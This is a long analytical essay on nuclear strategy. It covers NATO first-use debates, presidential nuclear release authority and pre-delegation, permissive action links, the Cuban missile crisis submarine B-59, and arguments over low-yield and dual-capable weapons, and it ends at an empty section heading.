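The historian Francis Gavin goes further. In *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001), he challenged the idea that American strategy in Europe had really changed, and he developed the case in a later book. As Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013) summarise it in *Roundtable Review*, keeping troops in Europe sent dollars abroad, which worried the Kennedy administration so much that it never committed itself to serious conventional combat there. Like Eisenhower, Kennedy relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces.

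McNamara's figures partly support Gavin. He told the allies in 1963 that American forces in NATO Europe cost about $1.7 billion a year in foreign exchange, and he devoted much of his speech to the problem. But Hymans sums up Gavin's view as being that the change was "almost entirely rhetorical", which is too strong, because the United States added many divisions and squadrons in this period and was buying conventional and nuclear options at the same time.

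### Did the Soviet Union cooperate?

Schelling thought the conventional buildup mattered more than the allies' quarrels suggest, because the Soviet Union also invested in aircraft for conventional bombing. He called this unacknowledged arms control, as real as a signed treaty obliging both sides to invest in conventional forces. He considered it the most important East-West arms understanding of the Cold War, except possibly the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

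The spending is good evidence that Soviet leaders wanted the option of a conventional war, but weaker evidence of a shared interest in restraint, because they may simply have wanted to win. Warsaw Pact war plans published after the Cold War included heavy nuclear strikes on western Europe. Soviet conventional forces also reduced Moscow's need to use nuclear weapons first but increased NATO's, because NATO's armies might collapse sooner.

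### The no-first-use proposal of 1982

In the spring of 1982, four former American officials suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO should consider giving up first use of nuclear weapons. They were McNamara, Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the former ambassador to Moscow George Kennan, and the arms negotiator Gerard Smith (Time, *Four foreign policy experts question the "first-use" doctrine*). They argued in *Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* that a policy from the days of American superiority now endangered both the alliance and the world, and that nobody had given a convincing reason to expect even a small nuclear exchange to stay small.

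They argued that NATO would have to restore confidence in its conventional forces and settle its political differences before making the pledge. They recognised that West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, would feel the change most. Bundy and McNamara sent President Reagan a summary and offered to help if he wanted to consider the idea further.

Four West Germans replied in the journal's next issue: the political scientist Karl Kaiser, the former defence minister Georg Leber, the Christian Democratic politician Alois Mertes and the retired general Franz-Josef Schulze. They said NATO's purpose was to prevent all war, and the Americans had focused too narrowly on preventing nuclear war. They argued that a pledge would free the Soviet Union from the risk of nuclear attack on its own territory, making a conventional invasion easier to contemplate. Modern conventional weapons would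 make such a war far more destructive for Germany than the last one. If the defence failed, West Germany would have to accept occupation, since its allies would have promised not to use the only weapons that could still prevent it.

The Germans were raising the objection of the 1960s again, with more force because they were now answering an actual proposal to renounce first use. The two groups differed over how believable a threat has to be. The Americans thought NATO's threat was too suicidal to deter reliably, while the Germans thought even a small chance of nuclear war would deter a cautious Soviet leadership. The Cold War did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union never attacked NATO and may never have wanted to.

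Others, including the historian Theodore Draper in The New York Review of Books, doubted that a pledge would change anything. A correspondent replied there that it would be more than an empty gesture, because NATO would have to abandon its plans to use tactical nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack. The Germans wanted to keep those plans. But stronger conventional forces were compatible with both positions, and in the 1980s they looked affordable. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, persuaded Enthoven that about 4 percent more spending, together with less waste, could produce an effective conventional defence.

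### The reversal after 1991

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, followed by the Soviet Union, and most of Moscow's former allies eventually joined NATO. This left Russia as the weaker conventional power. NATO had deployed eleven types of nuclear system in Europe in 1971, but only one remained by the time it published *Nuclear Planning Group* in 2017. Russia, by contrast, came to rely more on nuclear weapons. Watts judged in 2013 that Russian doctrine envisaged using a few weapons of very low yield to "de-escalate" a conventional war. Specialists dispute how firmly Russia adopted this idea, but it closely resembles the demonstrative and selective strikes in MC 14/3, which likewise appealed to NATO when it expected to lose a conventional war.

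Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection have since led Europe to rearm. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, including 3.5 percent on core military requirements. The European Union created a €150 billion fund for arms loans. Germany relaxed its constitutional borrowing limit to pay for defence and is building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania.

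Governments present this as deterrence and as a way to depend less on the United States, and seldom mention the nuclear threshold. But they want an effect close to the one McNamara wanted. Although NATO as a whole is stronger than Russia, Russia might seize part of a Baltic state before reinforcements arrived, then threaten nuclear attack against anyone who tried to retake it. NATO's planners described much the same danger in MC 14/3: a quick attack with limited aims, followed by a call for negotiations. Troops already in place could stop the seizure, so NATO wouldn't have to choose between accepting it and risking nuclear war.

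This should raise NATO's threshold, but it could lower Russia's, because a government that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The risk depends partly on which forces Europe buys. Infantry, mines and air defences in Lithuania threaten Russia only if it attacks, whereas large numbers of missiles that can reach Russian command posts and nuclear bases could give Moscow a reason to fire early in a crisis.

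## Who can release nuclear weapons, and how is unauthorised use prevented?

The taboo and the tradition of non-use restrain an army only if the people who accept them also control the nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of these weapons in Europe, many with troops who would be the first to meet a Soviet attack. McNamara never meant to advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, but that mattered little if a battery commander could fire one on his own judgement.

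### How the president got control

In July 1945 no rule reserved the decision to use the atomic bomb for the president. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved the order to attack Japan, while Truman informally went along with plans already under way. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces presidential control to this reply.

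The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission unless the president directed otherwise, but it did not specify who could order an attack. Without custody, the armed forces could not use the bombs on their own. In July 1948 they formally asked for them, arguing that whoever had to deliver the bombs should be familiar with them and that authority should not be split, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, objected, and Truman sided with him.

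There was still no written rule about who would decide. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked for one, noting that the Joint Chiefs might otherwise act on their own initiative. The National Security Council responded that September with a paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president. The White House correction of November 1950 based his authority on the law, although no statute mentioned it. Officials began only later to argue that the power is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, which is how the Congressional Research Service describes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* describes it as resting largely on policy tradition.

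Civilian custody of nuclear weapons did not last. The Atomic Energy Commission could store the removable nuclear cores of early bombs separately, but later bombs were sealed with the core inside. The armed forces also wanted weapons they could fire at short notice. By January 1961, when Eisenhower left office, they held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons, so the president's control depended on soldiers waiting for his order.

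### Eisenhower's advance permission

Eisenhower also gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without waiting for his order, which is called pre-delegation. In late 1956 he approved instructions that let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he extended advance authority to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) says this was because a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the president before he could order a reply.

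A summary that Bundy wrote for President Johnson in 1964 shows that the permission to use nuclear weapons varied with the kind of attack. The National Security Archive later published the summary with the original guidelines.

| Attack | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening American territory | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or at sea | None |
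| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | Every effort consistent with preserving his command |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union (Strategic Air Command only) | Every effort consistent with preserving his command |

The permission for forces abroad allowed them to use nuclear weapons first. If Soviet troops overran the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could respond with nuclear ones. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower had reservations about this and kept tightening the wording. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and their authority was to lapse as soon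 as they could reach the president or his successor. He accepted the remaining risk partly because he thought Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy neither revoked the instructions nor reissued them. In *MAD Fiction*, Blair (2014) attributes this to Kennedy's worry about overruling Eisenhower, a revered general. Blair, a former missile launch officer, adds that General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy.

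McNamara decided after that crisis that pre-delegation was a mistake, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended much the same instructions to Johnson, who approved them. During that year's election campaign Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. He told voters in Detroit that using nuclear weapons was a political decision of the highest order, though he had already given several generals permission to make it. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

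Johnson changed the pre-delegation instructions in October 1968. The old instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied regardless of which country was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Rostow told Johnson, "This was dangerous" (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s, but whether any of it remains is secret.

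### Locks and codes

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. The United States developed these locks because it had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies' forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one, and Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans for locks. The Joint Chiefs objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

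On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options in a text included in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the widest option, at about $23 million.

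Most bombs and the longer-range missiles were to have an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that were hard to convert, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, which was too small and might be too close to the front.

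Wiesner expected these locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops in battle from firing without orders. They would not defeat an organised group that had captured a weapon and had time to work on it. He also pointed out that officers at any level could hold the code. If a government gives it to the officer guarding the weapon, the lock no longer prevents that officer from using the weapon without the government's approval.

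Many weapons outside Europe went without locks for years. According to Blair, crews of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, needed no unlock code before 1977. The navy did not use permissive action links at sea because, according to Columbia University, an enemy was unlikely to capture a ship's weapons, no foreigners had custody of them, and communication with submarines was unreliable. Launching from a submarine instead required several keys and most of the crew to take part. Submariners saw little wrong with this arrangement. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* says that supporters of land-based missiles were the first to complain, in the late 1970s. The navy added a coded control to its missile submarines in the 1990s.

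### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always work when its leader orders an attack, and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), he describes American policy as swinging between "assertive" control, in which civilians keep tight control of the weapons, and "delegative" control, in which they leave more to the military.

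A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose an officer has a 1 percent chance of firing without orders and a 1 percent chance of failing to fire when ordered. If two such officers must both turn a key, and they err independently:

- chance of an unauthorised launch: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000
- chance that an ordered launch fails: 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2 percent

If two officers err independently, requiring both to turn a key makes an unauthorised launch a hundred times less likely and only doubles the chance that a valid launch order fails. In practice the gain is smaller, because two officers who read the same false report may make the same mistake.

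Central control becomes much riskier if an enemy can destroy the centre. Secret American studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and cut their communications, and missiles from submarines off the coast could arrive in about six minutes. Codes that only the president could release might then be useless. The Minuteman force partly addressed this problem by allowing a single two-person crew to vote to launch its whole squadron of 50 missiles. The missiles would launch after a delay of at least half an hour unless another surviving crew vetoed the launch.

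Soviet leaders feared the same kind of attack but, according to Blair, detested pre-delegation. They dug deep bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to retaliate if they were killed. Blair describes the system as automated, but according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), officers in a protected bunker would make the final decision. Both countries also prepared to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. This kept the decision with the leader but gave him only minutes to make it, possibly on false information. In 1979, for example, American command centres received a simulation of a full Soviet attack from a forgotten training tape. Aiming at an enemy's command centres can therefore give that enemy reasons to loosen control of its weapons or to fire sooner.

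### Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba

The medium-range missiles that Kennedy discovered in Cuba in October 1962 could reach American cities. As far as historians know, their crews could not fire them without codes from Moscow. The Soviet force also had 98 tactical warheads that its officers could have used without a code: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The National Security Archive (2013) reports that American intelligence never found the warheads. It photographed the Luna launchers, which could fire either conventional or nuclear rockets, but planners discounted the chance that they had nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned that the warheads had been in Cuba at a conference in Havana in 1992.

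Accounts differ on whether the Soviet officers had permission to use these weapons. In September the defence ministry drafted an order allowing them to use the weapons against an American attack if they could not contact Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. One of the operation's planners, General Anatoly Gribkov, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the permission orally, and other veterans agreed. Some historians maintain that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, never had that authority.

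*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), sent on 27 October, forbade Pliyev to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect support for Gribkov's account, since Moscow evidently worried about what its officers might do. But Malinovsky wrote that he was "categorically" confirming the prohibition, which would also make sense if the officers had never had permission.

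According to the Archive, Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an American landing. McNamara later agreed that they would have used the weapons "rather than lose them", according to the Nuclear Museum. The troops had the means to fire them, but after 27 October they would have had to either receive an order from Moscow or disobey one.

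Kennedy wanted a new order to make sure that nobody fired the American missiles in Turkey without his knowledge if the Soviet Union attacked them. Paul Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defence, told him that the Joint Chiefs objected to a new order because they thought it "compromises their standing instructions". According to the History News Network account of the recording, Nitze also explained that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO would require immediate execution of the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war".

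Soviet leaders at first intended to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba after the crisis and train Cubans to operate them. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, spent much of November negotiating with Fidel Castro and realised that Moscow could not control him. Mikoyan proposed telling the Cubans that an "unpublished law" prohibited the transfer. The warheads left on 1 December.

### Submarine B-59

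Malinovsky's ban went to the commander in Cuba and covered missiles and aircraft. It did not mention the four Soviet submarines nearby, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American logs confirm that on 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. They also confirm that it came up that night, with its batteries nearly exhausted.

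*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the best-known account of what happened aboard B-59, given by Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. Orlov said that while B-59 was still submerged, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. In his account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted a political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

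Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in a 2012 interview that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, Savitsky was on the conning tower and thought the Americans were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

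Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997 (English translation in National Security Archive, 2022). He described searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, which he said had dazed Savitsky. He said a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and never learned that the shots were meant to miss. He left out his own part and avoided the subject of nuclear use, since he resented journalists for publicising the story.

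The evidence that Savitsky called for the torpedo is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. It consists mostly of officers' recollections from more than thirty years later, and Ketov was not on board. The popular story that three officers held a formal vote and Arkhipov alone refused goes further than either Orlov's or Ketov's account. Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet captains to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. No leader in Moscow or Washington would have chosen to start a nuclear war then, and Kennedy did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

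### Who decides now

British submarine crews can still launch their nuclear missiles without a code from London. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter for each of the country's four missile submarines, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's command or using the captain's own judgement. An enemy therefore cannot count on escaping retaliation by destroying London, but Britain has to trust the crews not to fire without authorisation.

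Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have communication briefcases, and outside specialists disagree about whether the president needs either man's cooperation. Russia is thought to keep most tactical warheads in central storage, under a separate directorate of the defence ministry. Troops would have to collect the warheads before using them, which makes a repeat of the situation in Cuba less likely. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

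The American president may consult advisers before ordering a nuclear strike but does not need their consent. The Congressional Research Service says military leaders must carry out the president's order. They can refuse an illegal order, but lawyers have usually already reviewed the prepared attack plans. In 1974, when Nixon was close to resigning, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal authority to block a nuclear order.

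Locks and codes can stop a sergeant, or someone who has captured a weapon, from using it. They cannot stop a president who has decided on a nuclear attack, because the president has the codes and the system is designed to carry out presidential orders. The better the system works, the more reliably the attack follows. Central control therefore makes the taboo more effective if the leader shares it, but leaves little else to restrain a leader who does not.

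Some critics therefore want the president to need someone else's agreement before using nuclear weapons first. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that a first-use order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Others would require Congress to declare war before any first use. Supporters point out that a president considering first use usually has time to consult others, unlike one responding to incoming missiles, who has only minutes.

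Opponents answer that a second vote would make American threats less believable to enemies and to allies who rely on them. That is a real drawback, because the United States still threatens first use to protect its allies, as NATO did under flexible response. A second vote might also be a weak safeguard, since the president appoints both officials and could replace them. Congress is more independent, but its deliberations would be slow and hard to keep secret. Any second voter who saw the same mistaken intelligence as the president might agree to the launch.

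## Do low-yield and dual-capable weapons erode the firebreak?

Locks and codes leave the decision to a leader, who may decide differently depending on the size of the weapon. A president who would never order a strike that killed a million people might order one that killed two hundred soldiers. Critics therefore think low-yield weapons make nuclear war more likely. Supporters think these weapons make it less likely, because an enemy has less reason to strike first if it finds the threat of retaliation believable.

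Dual-capable weapons can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The problem is that they can confuse an adversary, not that they make nuclear use more tempting, because a firebreak helps only if both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it.

### The case for erosion

A leader considering a nuclear strike must weigh deaths, fallout and foreign outrage, and a smaller weapon reduces all three. In the survey by Allison and colleagues, the expected death toll influenced Americans' choices more than any other factor. Planners can also propose small weapons for targets that would not justify a large warhead, such as a tank column, a ship or a bunker. More frequent proposals make it more likely that some leader will agree, and both sides would then lose the one limit they could recognise without negotiating.

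Most of the danger therefore comes from the war that might follow the first small strike. The chance of a general nuclear war is the chance of first use multiplied by the chance that first use escalates:

- large weapons only: 1% × 80% = 0.8%
- small weapons, escalation less likely: 2% × 60% = 1.2%

The percentages are invented, but if small weapons double the chance of first use, they must also more than halve the chance of escalation, in this case to below 40 percent, to reduce the risk of general war.

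### The case for matching options

Supporters of low-yield weapons argue that having them helps deter an enemy from using its own. Suppose Russia invades a Baltic state, starts to lose and fires a 5-kiloton weapon at a NATO air base. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) describes the problem for a president who has only large warheads, who would have to choose between doing nothing and replying with "overwhelming, world-ending force". A Russian leader who expected the president to do nothing might take the risk. If the president could reply with a weapon of similar size, Russia would have less to gain by firing.

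Lyons (2026) argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that a force able to retaliate massively may still be inadequate if it lacks credible options for a regional war. The Pentagon claimed in its 2018 nuclear review that low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold" (quoted in CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*).

The United States already had low-yield weapons in 2018, since some of its B61 bombs could be set to 0.3 kilotons. Supporters reply that an aircraft carrying such a bomb would probably need an ally's air base and would have to get past Russian air defences.

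A state can also respond to a small nuclear attack without using nuclear weapons. In 2022 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine, according to Bob Woodward's account, cited in *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026). The threat had force because American troops were not yet fighting, and a similar threat would have less force in a war where NATO was already using most of its conventional strength.

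### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

Supporters and critics of low-yield weapons agree that they are easier to use than larger ones. The supporters' case depends on this, because an enemy will believe a threat only if a president might carry it out. The two sides disagree about what would happen after a weapon was used. If a small nuclear reply would probably lead to general war, threatening it is nearly as suicidal as threatening a large one. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) warns that there is no guarantee that even the smallest nuclear use would stay limited. Supporters can accept this and still think a fair chance of limiting the war is better than no chance.

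An enemy's beliefs about whether a nuclear war can stay limited matter as much as whether it actually can. A Russian leader who was certain that any nuclear explosion meant general war would have no reason to fire a small weapon, and the United States would not need small weapons to match his. Such weapons are useful against a leader who thinks a limited nuclear war is possible, but by buying them, the United States may persuade him that Americans think so too.

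Researchers and officials have turned to wargames because history cannot settle the question. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had any.

### Proud Prophet and later games

In June 1983 the Pentagon began a secret wargame called Proud Prophet, with several hundred participants. Thomas Schelling had suggested it and led the umpires. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, made the final decisions for the NATO side, using stand-ins to hide their involvement.

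War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the war game from participants' accounts, because the declassified report is heavily redacted. The Soviet side released a biological agent in Bonn, invaded West Germany and attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons. When its troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded with similar weapons, and the front stabilised. Both sides then used larger weapons, wrecking ports and bridges across Europe. Next came strategic strikes on military targets, which also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear response that NATO had planned in MC 14/3, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

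The American players had assumed that limited nuclear strikes would make the Soviet side accept a ceasefire. Paul Bracken, who wrote about the game, recalled that Weinberger and Vessey discarded several strategies afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

Proud Prophet identified a plausible path from artillery shells to general war and a mistaken assumption in American plans. It could not show what Moscow would have done, because the "Soviet" players were Americans working from American estimates of Soviet plans. The game also ran only once. War on the Rocks distinguishes games meant to teach from games meant to answer a question, and researchers design some of the second kind to be played many times.

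Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Nuclear war games* (2024) summarises a game about a war between the United States and China that was run 15 times. Three runs ended in general nuclear war. Even if the runs were independent, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, and that rate would apply to the game, not to a real crisis. The designers left out ethics and broader politics, and concluded that American diplomacy mattered much more than nuclear brinkmanship.

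In other games, the designers decide in advance that someone will use a nuclear weapon. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia enters a Baltic state and then uses nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat. Players can compare possible responses in such a game, but they can't learn from it how likely Russia is to use nuclear weapons.

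### The neutron bomb and the ban on new small weapons

In the 1970s NATO wanted a way to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany without flattening the towns around them. Armour protects a crew against blast much better than against neutrons, so a 1-kiloton neutron warhead could disable tank crews at roughly the same distance as an ordinary 10-kiloton weapon, with far less damage to buildings. Supporters thought this made NATO's threat to use the weapon more believable, because West Germany might survive its own defence, and critics objected to it for the same reason.

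President Carter postponed production of neutron warheads in 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the warheads stayed in the United States, and the army retired them after the Cold War. The Soviet Union never attacked NATO, so deterrence did not depend on having neutron weapons in Europe. But NATO had thousands of other tactical nuclear weapons there, so the case provides little evidence about whether deterrence would have worked without any.

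The argument returned after the Gulf War of 1991. Two analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard, proposed new weapons with yields of 10, 100 and 1,000 tons for use against regional dictators. In 1993 Congress prohibited research and development that could lead to a new weapon of less than 5 kilotons. The ban did not cover existing weapons, including bombs with yield settings well below that limit.

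President George W. Bush's administration persuaded Congress to repeal the ban in 2003. Officials complained that it discouraged scientists from even studying ways to destroy buried bunkers and stores of chemical or biological weapons. Congress still required its specific approval before engineers could develop such a weapon, and it soon refused to fund new designs. The next American low-yield warhead appeared about fifteen years later. Lifting the ban therefore had little effect until an administration wanted a particular weapon and Congress agreed to fund it.

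### The W76-2 and the sea-launched cruise missile

In its 2018 review, the Pentagon asked for the W76-2, an 8-kiloton version of an existing 90-kiloton submarine warhead. Officials hoped to correct what they considered a mistaken Russian belief that a small first strike would give Russia an advantage. A submarine missile also arrives quickly and needs no foreign base. USS *Tennessee* took the first W76-2s to sea at the end of 2019.

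Critics pointed out that a Russian radar operator could not tell what the missile was carrying. The same type of missile normally carries several warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. Supporters replied that a single missile could not disarm Russia, so Russian leaders could afford to wait until it landed. They probably could wait in a calm moment, but they would be deciding in the middle of a nuclear war.

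The Pentagon's 2018 plan also included a nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which had removed its older ones from ships in 1991. President Biden kept the W76-2 but tried to cancel the new missile. Congress funded it anyway, and the navy plans to field it by 2032, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). Liang also reports that a new air-launched cruise missile with an adjustable yield is entering full production.

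If submarines that fire conventional cruise missiles also carry the nuclear one, an enemy will have no reliable way to tell whether an incoming cruise missile is nuclear. The W76-2 creates a different doubt, about the size of a nuclear attack.

### Russia's tactical weapons

The US government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical nuclear warheads, while the United States has about 200. Russia's arsenal includes warheads for short-range missiles, aircraft bombs, torpedoes and air-defence missiles. Both countries made large cuts after 1991, but no treaty has limited these weapons. Russia kept more of them partly because its conventional forces had become weaker than NATO's. Pakistan had a similar worry about India when it built its short-range Nasr missile.

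Western analysts disagree about whether Russia has a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", meaning ending a conventional war with a few small nuclear strikes. The idea goes back at least to 1999, when three Russian officers wrote in a military journal about using nuclear weapons for "de-escalation". The Heritage Foundation (2025) treats it as established doctrine and thinks it could strain NATO's promise of mutual defence to breaking point. It also suspects that China plans to escalate pre-emptively to make an enemy retreat, which could involve nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan.

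A Stimson Center commentary examines the evidence for the Russian strategy. During the Cold War, American planners prepared graduated nuclear strikes, assuming that the Kremlin thought as they did. They later learned from Soviet war plans that the Soviet military did not believe in controlling escalation. Russia's large tactical arsenal is weak evidence of such a strategy, because the Soviet Union had one too.

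Internal Russian documents provide some evidence for the Heritage Foundation's side. In 2024, the Financial Times reported on leaked military files from 2008 to 2014 that showed officers training to use tactical nuclear weapons at a lower threshold than Russia admitted publicly. But when Russia was losing Kherson in 2022, a situation close to the one the theory describes, its political leaders did not treat the defeat as sufficient reason to order a tactical nuclear strike, and Russian forces withdrew.

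The dispute affects which weapons the United States chooses. If Russian leaders believe a nuclear war can stay limited, a small American reply might persuade them to stop. If they doubt this, like their Soviet predecessors, they might respond with a much larger attack, as the Soviet players did in the Proud Prophet war game.

### Missiles that could carry either warhead

China's DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American base on Guam. Crews can fit it with a conventional or a nuclear warhead and train to use both. Americans tracking a DF-26 towards Guam could not identify the warhead before it exploded. If they bombed DF-26 launchers earlier in the war to protect their ships from conventional attack, they might destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders might think that was the purpose.

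Russia first fired the Oreshnik, another dual-capable missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Russia notified the United States shortly before the launch through a channel meant to prevent accidental nuclear war. Russia has fired many other dual-capable missiles at Ukraine since 2022, and no country has mistaken one for the start of a nuclear war and responded with nuclear weapons.

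Those launches suggest that doubt about whether a missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead does not often cause disaster by itself. However, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to fire back, and the United States could see that it was not the target. A country that feared losing its own nuclear forces would find it harder to wait for the missile to land.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

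James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". His 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, focuses on warning and communications systems. American satellites that detect nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, so they help defend American forces in a regional war. China or Russia would therefore have an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites. The United States might mistake such an attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. It might also escalate early because it feared losing the information it would need to intercept or destroy enemy missiles later.

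In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how conventional attacks could lead to nuclear use. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have conventional reasons to attack missile bases, radars, command posts and submarines, some of which might also serve China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might see their ability to retaliate shrinking and suspect that the United States meant to disarm them. Limited nuclear use could then look like their least bad option, despite China's pledge of no first use, even though neither side had set out to cross the firebreak.

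China had fewer than 300 warheads when Talmadge wrote and has about 620 now, so it would take a much longer campaign to threaten its ability to retaliate. But more launchers that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads give American forces more chances to hit a nuclear-armed one by mistake.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia have tested part of the argument. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that warns of nuclear missiles in May 2024 and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces among the possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine could not follow the attacks with a nuclear strike, and most of Russia's nuclear force was untouched. Acton and Talmadge had in mind a heavier campaign by a nuclear power.

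A government can reduce the risk by keeping nuclear missiles in separate units and by avoiding targets connected with nuclear forces. But separate nuclear missiles are easier for an enemy to identify, and if an air force spares a command post shared by nuclear and conventional forces, that post can keep directing conventional attacks.

### The Pentagon review of 2026

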